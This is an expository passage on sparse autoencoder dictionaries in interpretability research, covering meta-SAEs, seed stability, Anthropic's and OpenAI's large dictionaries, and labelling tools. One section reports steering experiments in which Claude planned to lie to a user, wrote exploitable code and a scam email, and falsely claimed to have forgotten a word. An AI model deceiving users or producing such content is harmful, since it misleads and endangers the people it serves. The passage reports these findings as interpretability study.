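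Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by collecting only the novel latents from each successive width and retraining the directions. One of these "Frankenstein" dictionaries, with 40,214 latents, reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. The comparison is unfair because the Frankenstein dictionaries use many more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary with 12,288.

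### Meta-SAEs and the parts of "Einstein"

The stitching results count against narrow dictionaries being complete. To test whether the latents of a wide dictionary are atomic, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, trained a second sparse autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. Each of the 49,152 directions served as one training example, and the second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, approximated it as

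**d**ᵢ ≈ **c** + Σⱼ mᵢⱼ **e**ⱼ

Here **c** is a fixed offset, the **e**ⱼ are the directions of the meta-latents, and only a few of the weights mᵢⱼ are above zero. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction. The version that Leask and colleagues report explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

One latent in the wide dictionary fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its direction breaks down as follows:

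| Meta-latent | Weight |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomy and the cosmos | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

As with the labrador latent in the toy example, the sparsity penalty favours such a latent because a text that mentions Einstein is nearly always about a famous German scientist. The last part looks like the spelling information that Chanin and colleagues found in the latent for "short". The Einstein latent may still be monosemantic, but its direction looks divisible.

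Combinations of a few meta-latents from a short shared list reproduce more than half of the variance of the 49,152 directions, which would not be possible if the directions were unrelated. The meta-latents also resemble latents that narrower dictionaries learn directly from GPT-2. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from ordinary dictionaries of 768 to 6,144 latents and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Latents in the wide dictionary can therefore be described fairly well as combinations of latents from narrow ones.

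Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent's parts describe it in a meaningful way. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The other four options were random latents, so one recognisable part, such as "German", could often be enough to identify the right one.

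The 2024 post also tested the parts in GPT-2 small. Replacing the latent for Tokyo with the one for Paris made the model assign Tokyo the country, language, continent and currency of Paris. The researchers then edited the Tokyo direction by removing its parts for cities, names beginning with "T" and Japan, and adding a part from the Paris direction that covers features of Romance languages. After this edit, the model favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

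This is some evidence that the parts can be changed separately, although the separation was far from clean. Before the edit, the model gave "Japan" about 330 times the probability it gave "France" as Tokyo's country. Afterwards, it gave "Japan" less than three times the probability. Another edit made the model place Tokyo in France using a part for the word ending "-us", which has no obvious connection to the country. The researchers tested only a few pairs of cities.

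### Objections to the meta-SAE result

The researchers also chose the width of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could give every direction its own meta-latent, leaving "Einstein" undivided. With fewer than 2,304, the parts would probably be broader. The result therefore shows that the latents can be divided, but not where the division should stop. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues accept this, and say they would not be surprised if meta-latents were only as atomic as the latents of an ordinary dictionary of the same width.

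The six directions in the Einstein example also leave out much of the Einstein direction. They would account for only about 37% of its squared length if they were at right angles and the offset were zero. The rest could be specific to Einstein or have further parts.

A reader of the post objected that a small meta-SAE might partly compress even an ideal dictionary by ignoring rare properties. One of the researchers replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. But this reply assumes that the model's features have unrelated directions. If some lie close together, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, a meta-SAE could compress those too. Two latents might then share a part only because they resemble each other, without the model using that part on its own.

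Shi and colleagues make a related criticism, that the 2025 paper uses its meta-SAE to reconstruct decoder weights but doesn't test activations or interventions. The Tokyo edits address this only slightly.

Different methods also group different latents together. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues linked latents in the wide dictionary that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked those that resembled the same latent in a dictionary of 3,072 latents. They adjusted the second method to produce as many links as the first, but only 29% of the links were the same.

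### Changing only the random seed

Uniqueness is easier to test, because the width can stay the same. Training starts from random weights, so if there is only one good dictionary, runs with different seeds should arrive at the same latents in a different order. To check their stitching results, Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained with different seeds. Of the latents in one, 94% had a counterpart in the other with a decoder similarity above 0.7. The seed is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 43% of latents that were novel in the stitching experiment.

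Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They compared two dictionaries as follows:

1. Pair the latents one to one so that the average cosine similarity between their encoder rows is as high as possible. An existing method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds this pairing.
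2. Pair them again using the decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

The two Pythia dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear in most runs and others in almost none.

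Agreement between seeds fell as the dictionaries became wider and as more latents were active per token (a higher L0), and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because it becomes less common as L0 rises, while the disagreement grows.

Latents that appear in only one dictionary can still be easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a latent with a clear dashboard may not appear in another training run. Each run also lacks some interpretable latents that appear in other runs.

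### Which latents come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This percentage is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's because the test ignores the encoder, which makes it more lenient.

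They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. At the same layer and width, the shares depended strongly on the design:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
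| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

This helps to explain why Leask and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty and a narrow dictionary, found so much agreement. The L1 dictionaries reconstruct activations less accurately at a similar L0. But even where the accuracy is about the same, as in the second and third rows, the L1 dictionary is more stable, though it needs nearly three times as many active latents to reach that accuracy.

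Too little training does not fully explain the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for the TopK dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share settled at about 8%.

Unstable latents mostly matter less than stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

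Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy largely the same region of activation space, even though their directions differ, so these latents are not just noise. The triangle from the background section shows how this can happen. Three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point in a plane, and so can three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No latent in one set has a similarity above 0.5 to any in the other, so a matching test would pair none of them, even though the two dictionaries describe the same plane equally well.

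In a test on artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded plane is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent in a language model.

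### Attempts to make dictionaries consistent

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. The method requires training several dictionaries to produce one. Some of the latents also became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

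Agreement between dictionaries can also come from a shared starting point. Shi and colleagues review a study by Brzozowski and Chung of archetypal dictionaries, which tie latents to examples in the data to make them more stable. These dictionaries all started from the same initial weights, and the design had no advantage when the initial weights were independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries used the same random seed, so matches between them may also exaggerate how reproducible the latents are.

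Later papers, such as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), use Paulo and Belrose's matching procedure to measure consistency. Latents with similar directions may still affect the output differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether matched latents have similar effects. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

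### Is there a right dictionary?

A single true dictionary could still exist. Training can end in many different local optima, so runs may disagree only because the method fails to find the best one. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend looking for them with other methods. Latents that reappear in nearly every run would be natural candidates, but they can still be wrong. The L1 dictionaries were the most stable, but the L1 penalty also rewards absorption, so every run could produce a dog latent that does not activate on labradors.

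Several dictionaries may also be valid at different resolutions. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues compare this to describing living things as organisms or as cells. The weekday latents fit this comparison well, but latents that combine parts of several narrow ones do not. Differences between seeds do not fit it either, because dictionaries of the same width should have the same resolution. In those cases, the plane or larger subspace that the latents share may be a better unit than any single direction.

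Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, to be judged by what researchers can do with it. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several widths for each task. When they used single latents to classify texts in eight datasets, the effect of width varied by dataset.

This view sets a lower standard for sparse autoencoders, but it gives up one of the original hopes for them. Paulo and Belrose recall that researchers wanted to list all of a model's features to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. If the latents depend on the dictionary's width and seed, then not finding a latent for lying in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, since another dictionary might contain one.

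## Claude 3 Sonnet: dictionaries of up to 34 million latents

After the 2023 experiment, it was unclear whether the method would work, or be affordable, on the large models people use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model, released in March 2024. They used the fine-tuned assistant. Anthropic does not publish the model or its size, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

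The researchers trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features. They also suspected that large models spread single features over several layers. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all previous layers, so the vector at the halfway point should combine the parts of a feature that earlier layers contributed, but it lacks any parts that later layers add.

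### Choosing the width and the training time

The recipe was close to that of Bricken and colleagues, with a small change to the loss:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The penalty now multiplies each activation by the length of the latent's direction, so the directions no longer need a fixed length.

The cost of training is proportional to the width multiplied by the number of training steps. A researcher with a fixed budget can therefore train a wide dictionary briefly or a narrow one for longer. Templeton and colleagues chose between these options with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller runs:

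1. Train autoencoders with many combinations of width and number of steps, and record the final loss of each.
2. For each compute budget, find the combination with the lowest loss.
3. Fit a power law to the best width and another to the best number of steps.
4. Find the best learning rate at several budgets and extrapolate the trend to the larger runs.

The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power of compute, and the best dictionary width grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. For example, if the best width grew as compute to the power 0.6, then with 100 times as much compute, the best dictionary would be about 16 times as wide and trained for about 6.3 times as many steps.

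This procedure finds the dictionary with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, which may not be the most useful dictionary. The researchers found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they called the loss an imperfect measure and had little confidence that it was the best one. Absorption, as in the dog example, is a specific reason for doubt because it also lowers the loss.

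They trained dictionaries of three widths. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. The share of dead latents, those that did not fire on any of 10 million tokens, rose steeply with width:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
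| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The widest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. The researchers expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

### From one San Francisco latent to eleven

Templeton and colleagues mapped latents from all three dictionaries together, placing those with similar directions close together. One latent for San Francisco in the narrowest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. The eleven have directions close to the original's but represent more specific things.

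The number of latents in this family grew about as fast as the number of live latents in the whole dictionary. One family is not enough to establish a rule, and the count depends on how close and how related a latent must be to be included.

Latents near each other also tend to have related meanings. In the widest dictionary, the nearest neighbours of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County are further away, and latents for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still. Around a latent for immunology, there are separate groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines and other techniques. Latents for legal and social "immunity" form another group well apart from these.

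Some latents in a wider dictionary are new rather than split from latents in a narrower one. The two wider dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near their San Francisco latents, and none of the nearest latents in the narrowest dictionary seems related to earthquakes. Bussmann and Leask also found both finer and entirely new latents in GPT-2.

General latents can stay active alongside more specific ones. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the widest dictionary are those for this bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The latent for the bridge itself has not fully absorbed the general ones, at least on this phrase.

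### How common a concept must be

Splitting gives more detail on concepts a dictionary already covers. To find out which concepts the dictionaries still lacked, the researchers tested lists of known concepts in three steps:

1. Give the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and record the five latents that fire most strongly on the last token.
2. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write a description of what each of these latents fires on.
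3. Have a person judge whether any description names the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

A description that mentioned physicists of the mid-20th century "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the test misses any borough latent that is not among the five most active.

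The researchers then compared coverage with how often a name appears in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. They used 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. All were single words with few other common meanings, although a few, such as "lead", still caused false matches. Dictionaries almost always had latents for elements that appear often in the text and lacked them for elements that rarely appear.

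In all four categories, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This threshold was roughly once in a million tokens for the narrowest dictionary, which had about a million live latents, and roughly once in 12 million for the widest. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries almost coincided.

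By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples to learn its concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute, measured as width multiplied by training steps, then grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute, even if the share of dead latents did not rise.

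Templeton and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item occurs about 1/*n* as often as the most common one. If concepts follow this law, a threshold inversely proportional to the number of live latents means that the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to the number of live latents. This growth would be slower if curved features used up most of the new latents, as in the simulation by Michaud and colleagues. The coverage study is therefore some evidence against severe crowding out, although it includes only three dictionaries and only single-word concepts.

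The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The study also can't show whether a concept has to be common in the language model's training data to get its own latent, or only in the autoencoder's, because the two datasets were very similar.

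The researchers had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and no way to tell whether they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with the same methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

### Ratings of the latents

A program could check whether text fitted an interpretation like Arabic script, but not one like tourist attractions, so the researchers had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well texts fitted the interpretation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the interpretation cleanly identifies the text). They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, covering the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, famous monuments and transport infrastructure.

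Strong activations of all four latents matched their interpretations closely, and weaker ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other landmarks and similar bridges. The weakest activations of the transport latent include instructions on which holes in a component to use. These may be distantly related to tunnels, or they may be errors. The researchers picked these four because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings do not describe the typical latent.

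For a fairer comparison, "Scaling Monosemanticity" repeated the 2023 experiment's automated interpretability test on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, this time with Claude 3 Opus. The latents scored significantly higher than the neurons, and random latents also scored higher than random neurons on the 0-to-3 scale. In the narrowest dictionary, 82% of the sampled latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so few could be copies of single neurons.

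Sensitivity was harder to measure, because nobody knew how to collect an unbiased set of texts about an abstract concept. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language tested. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text activations. This is good evidence that the latent responds to the bridge itself and not to an English phrase, but it covers only one famous concept.

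### Steering the model

The researchers also steered the model by fixing one latent at a time at a chosen value, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic latent. Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge latent was fixed at ten times its highest observed activation. When the transport latent was fixed at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that would not otherwise have included one.

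A latent for errors in code fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. When the researchers set its activation to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model ignored a real bug and printed the result that correct code would have given.

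Another latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers fixed this latent at five times its maximum activation and asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

These results support the interpretations because the researchers had based them only on the texts and images that activate the latents. But the experiments set latents to values they never take on the data, such as ten times their observed maximum, or negative values, which the ReLU prevents. The experiments therefore show what the model does when a direction is very strong or reversed, which may differ from the latent's usual role.

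Ablation keeps closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave the model the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it should complete with "Sacramento". To estimate each latent's effect quickly, they computed

attributionᵢ = fᵢ (**d**ᵢ · ∇(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ is the score of "Sacramento", s₂ is the score of "Albany", the most likely wrong answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the activation vector. The formula assumes that the scores change in a straight line as the latent goes to zero. They then checked the estimates by actually setting each active latent to zero.

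The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Together they cover the steps needed to reach the answer. But the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal had the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten ranked highest by attribution.

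When the question was about the rival of Bryant's team, the latents for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects, but those for California and Los Angeles did not. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method found only latents tied to the input or output, possibly because the intermediate steps happened in other layers.

### Latents with alarming labels

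Some latents have labels such as "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "secrecy". Setting the secrecy latent to five times its maximum activation made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. Steering with a latent for unsafe code made it write a program with a memory error that attackers can exploit, and steering with one for scam emails made it write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

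The labels can sound more sinister than the texts that activate the features. The texts that most strongly activate "treacherous turns" include descriptions of a company that changes its promises after a takeover and a platform that adds advertisements once it dominates its market. For "biding time", many are lines of film dialogue about revenge. A model trained on human writing needs to represent such behavior to predict the next word.

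Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and they do not think the existence of these latents should change anyone's estimate of how dangerous the model is. They consider it more useful to ask when the latents fire, though even that can mislead. For example, questions such as "How do you feel?" activated latents for ghosts, robots and AI that escapes human control, but the model might use the last of these to explain that it is harmless.

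In one case, the researchers used a latent to correct a false statement by the model. They asked it to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A latent for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they held this latent at twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and said that it could not forget it. A latent for openness and honesty also worked. But the conflict latent responds to many kinds of dilemma, so an alarm based on it would probably go off in many innocent conversations.

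The researchers say their results do not show that any of these latents is useful for safety. They warn that a wider or narrower dictionary might group concepts such as dishonesty differently and change the results. They also warn that a latent's effects may not match the texts that activate it. They had not seen either problem in their experiments.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

In June 2024 OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Gao and colleagues, describes how it was trained on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. The dictionary used TopK, and few of its latents died. About 15 million were live by Anthropic's definition, more than in Anthropic's widest dictionary, which was about twice as wide.

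The OpenAI researchers also measured how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents, *n*, and the number active on each token, *k*. On their scale, an error of 1 means that the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation vector. At *k* = 32, their formula for GPT-4 becomes approximately

error ≈ 1.49 *n*^−0.163 + 0.20

For 131,072 latents this gives 0.42, and for 16.8 million it gives 0.30. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents. The second term doesn't depend on width, so if the formula holds beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested, even an enormous dictionary would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained at this sparsity. They suggest that part of the activation vector may be noise or have structure that this kind of dictionary can't capture. They also found that larger language models in the GPT-4 family need wider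 dictionaries to reach the same error.

Wider autoencoders for GPT-4 needed more training tokens before their error stopped improving, but the number grew only as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. A dictionary 100 times as wide would therefore need about 20 times as many tokens. The researchers expect this trend to end at some point, because each latent would otherwise get fewer and fewer examples to learn from.

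"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measures how much the reconstruction leaves out by substituting it for the true activations in GPT-4. The dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered, the usual measure, but the baseline for that score is setting the whole residual stream to zero, which is very easy to beat. The paper therefore also estimates the training compute needed to reach the same loss as the altered GPT-4, which is 10% of what GPT-4 used.

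On their other tests, wider dictionaries generally did better. For example, averaged over 61 tasks, they were better at providing a single latent that could answer a yes/no question about a text. The tests did not include absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues later found gets worse as dictionaries get wider.

Gao and colleagues also noticed that wide dictionaries make automatic descriptions less trustworthy. One latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a common method gives the description "fires on the word stop" a high score. Like the unweighted scores of the 2023 experiment, this method gives little weight to texts where a description wrongly predicts that the latent will fire, and the problem grows as latents become rarer and more specific.

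### Large dictionaries since 2024

OpenAI released a viewer for its GPT-4 dictionary, along with its code and a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but outside researchers cannot run their own experiments on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet. Most independent tests have therefore used dictionaries for open models, especially Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, where anyone can repeat the measurements of absorption and sensitivity described earlier. It is uncertain how far those measurements apply to the much larger private models.

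In 2024, Templeton and colleagues already wanted to go beyond ordinary sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs the activation vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output from a few active latents. Shi and colleagues' survey describes this as extending reconstruction from the activations to the layer's computation. A transcoder latent therefore describes a step the layer carries out, rather than something present at one point in the model. Templeton and colleagues expected difficulty if the model spreads a single feature over several layers, because a transcoder for one layer would capture only part of it.

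Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained both sparse autoencoders and transcoders for several experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but their main tool was a new method called the Jacobian lens. It uses gradients averaged over 1,000 prompts to find, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text. The result resembles a dictionary with one latent per token, but the method finds directions from their effects on the output rather than by reconstructing activations.

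J-space is the researchers' name for the set of vectors that a few of these directions can combine to produce. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions were active at a time in the middle layers, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. This small part had a large influence on what the model could report. When the researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it, they could change the answer by swapping the representation of one sport for that of another. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger part outside it, scaled to the same strength.

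They then compared the J-space with the directions of a sparse autoencoder's latents. Only a small fraction of the latents aligned with the J-space, and most of the others represented low-level syntax and bookkeeping. The comparison probably misses some latents for concepts that the model can put into words, because the Jacobian lens has no direction for words that span several tokens, such as "blackmail".

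This finding limits what we can infer from a dictionary's size. Most of its latents may describe routine processing, while relatively few represent the concepts the model can name and reason with. Variance explained is also a limited measure. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but a reconstruction at that level could still largely omit a component that carries less than 10%. Nobody has measured whether that component is missing from those dictionaries.

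## Dashboards for millions of latents: Neuronpedia and automatic labels

The widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 11.7 million live latents. At one minute per dashboard, a person would need almost a century of full-time work to read them all. Researchers therefore generate dashboards in bulk with software and use language models to label the latents.

### From Anthropic's interface to a public website

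Anthropic published its 2023 dashboards as interactive web pages, but they covered only its own small transformers. Callum McDougall then wrote sae_vis, an open-source library that produces similar pages for other models. *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) extends his code to large dictionaries. The user supplies a language model, a dictionary and a collection of texts. The program processes the latents in small batches (64 in one of its examples) and records their activations, logit weights and correlations. It also supports cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but span several layers of a model.

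Neuronpedia puts such dashboards online. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, which at first collected volunteers' explanations of neurons and later turned to sparse autoencoders. As of October 2026, it offers more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data. It covers models from GPT-2 small to recent open ones such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The dictionaries come from companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, and from individual researchers. The site also hosts transcoders, probes and the Jacobian lens.

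A latent's address on Neuronpedia consists of the model, the dictionary and the latent's index. For example, latent 650 in one of the dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small responds to measurements. The index is a position in a list, so latent 650 in another dictionary is normally unrelated, even if both dictionaries are for the same layer.

Visitors can type in their own text and see where a latent fires, which is a simple defence against the illusion from top examples. They can also steer a model with a latent, vote on its label, write a better label, or download the data behind the page.

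### One latent or one text

The sae_vis library can produce two kinds of page. One shows a single latent across many texts, so readers can see what it responds to. The other shows a single text and ranks the latents that are active on a chosen token, to show how the dictionary represents that token.

A researcher who wants to interpret a latent needs the view that shows which texts activate it. The view that shows which latents are active on a given text is better for finding out why a model gave a particular answer, or which latents fire where another one fails to. Bricken and colleagues found the latent for the Arabic prefix "al-" through this second view.

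The order of the list matters in the second view. In the Kobe Bryant example, some of the latents that affected Claude's answer most were much less active than others. The library can also rank latents by other measures.

A list of active latents is only as informative as its labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) shows labels for some of the latents active on a quotation that begins "I spoke with her". The researchers picked these latents without looking at their labels or scores. One label, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", is specific enough to check. Another covers nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", a category that includes much of the English language.

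### Writing a description and simulating activations

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method for labelling units automatically in 2023. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, and other researchers soon applied the method to latents. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record the unit's activations.
2. Show a second language model some texts that activate the unit, with the activation value next to each token, and ask for a short description.
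3. Give a language model the description and a text without its activation values, and ask it to predict the activation on every token. This step is called simulation.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

Suppose that a latent fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Its description is "the word stop", which is too broad. Treating each word as one token, the simulation might look like this:

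| Text | True activations | Predicted activations |
|---|---|---|
| They won't stop here | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 0 |
| The bus stop | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |

The correlation is 1 on the first text alone, but falls to 0.65 when both texts are included. The score therefore depends on whether the test includes texts like the second one. Researchers have usually tested on a mixture of strongly activating texts and random ones. Few random texts contain the word "stop", so these tests would seldom reveal the mistake.

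### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, proposed simpler tests in July 2024. These tests treat a description as a classifier that should separate the texts that activate the latent from those that don't.

In detection, a language model reads the description and several texts, and decides which texts activate the latent, without having to identify where in the text it activates. EleutherAI used five activating texts from each tenth of the latent's activation range, 50 in total, and 20 random texts that did not activate it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating texts that the model accepts and the share of non-activating texts that it rejects. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

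For the "stop" latent, suppose that half of the activating texts contain "don't stop" and the other half "won't stop", and that the language model applies each description correctly. The last column replaces the random texts with 20 texts about bus stops and the like:

| Description | Activating texts accepted | Balanced accuracy, random texts | Balanced accuracy, "stop" texts |
|---|---|---|---|
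| "stop" | 50 of 50 | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 25 of 50 | 75% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 of 50 | 100% | 100% |

The broad description does as well as the correct one and better than the narrow one against random texts, but no better than guessing against similar texts. A high detection score is therefore good evidence that a description is not too narrow, but weak evidence that it is not too broad.

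Fuzzing tests whether the description picks out the right tokens. The language model receives activating texts with some tokens marked and classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. In EleutherAI's version, five of every seven texts had correct marks and two had marks on other tokens. Fuzzing complements detection because a description that names the right token but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

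EleutherAI's first results with fuzzing were mixed. The language model recognised most correct marks but was very bad at spotting wrong ones, even though these were on random tokens. But in the later paper, fuzzing agreed best with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Because people rated the descriptions against individual texts, the comparison does little to test whether a label covers everything the latent does.

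The choice of examples also affects the label. Descriptions based on only the strongest activations were concise but often failed on weaker ones, while those based on the whole range covered more activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Descriptions from the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored about as well as a human's.

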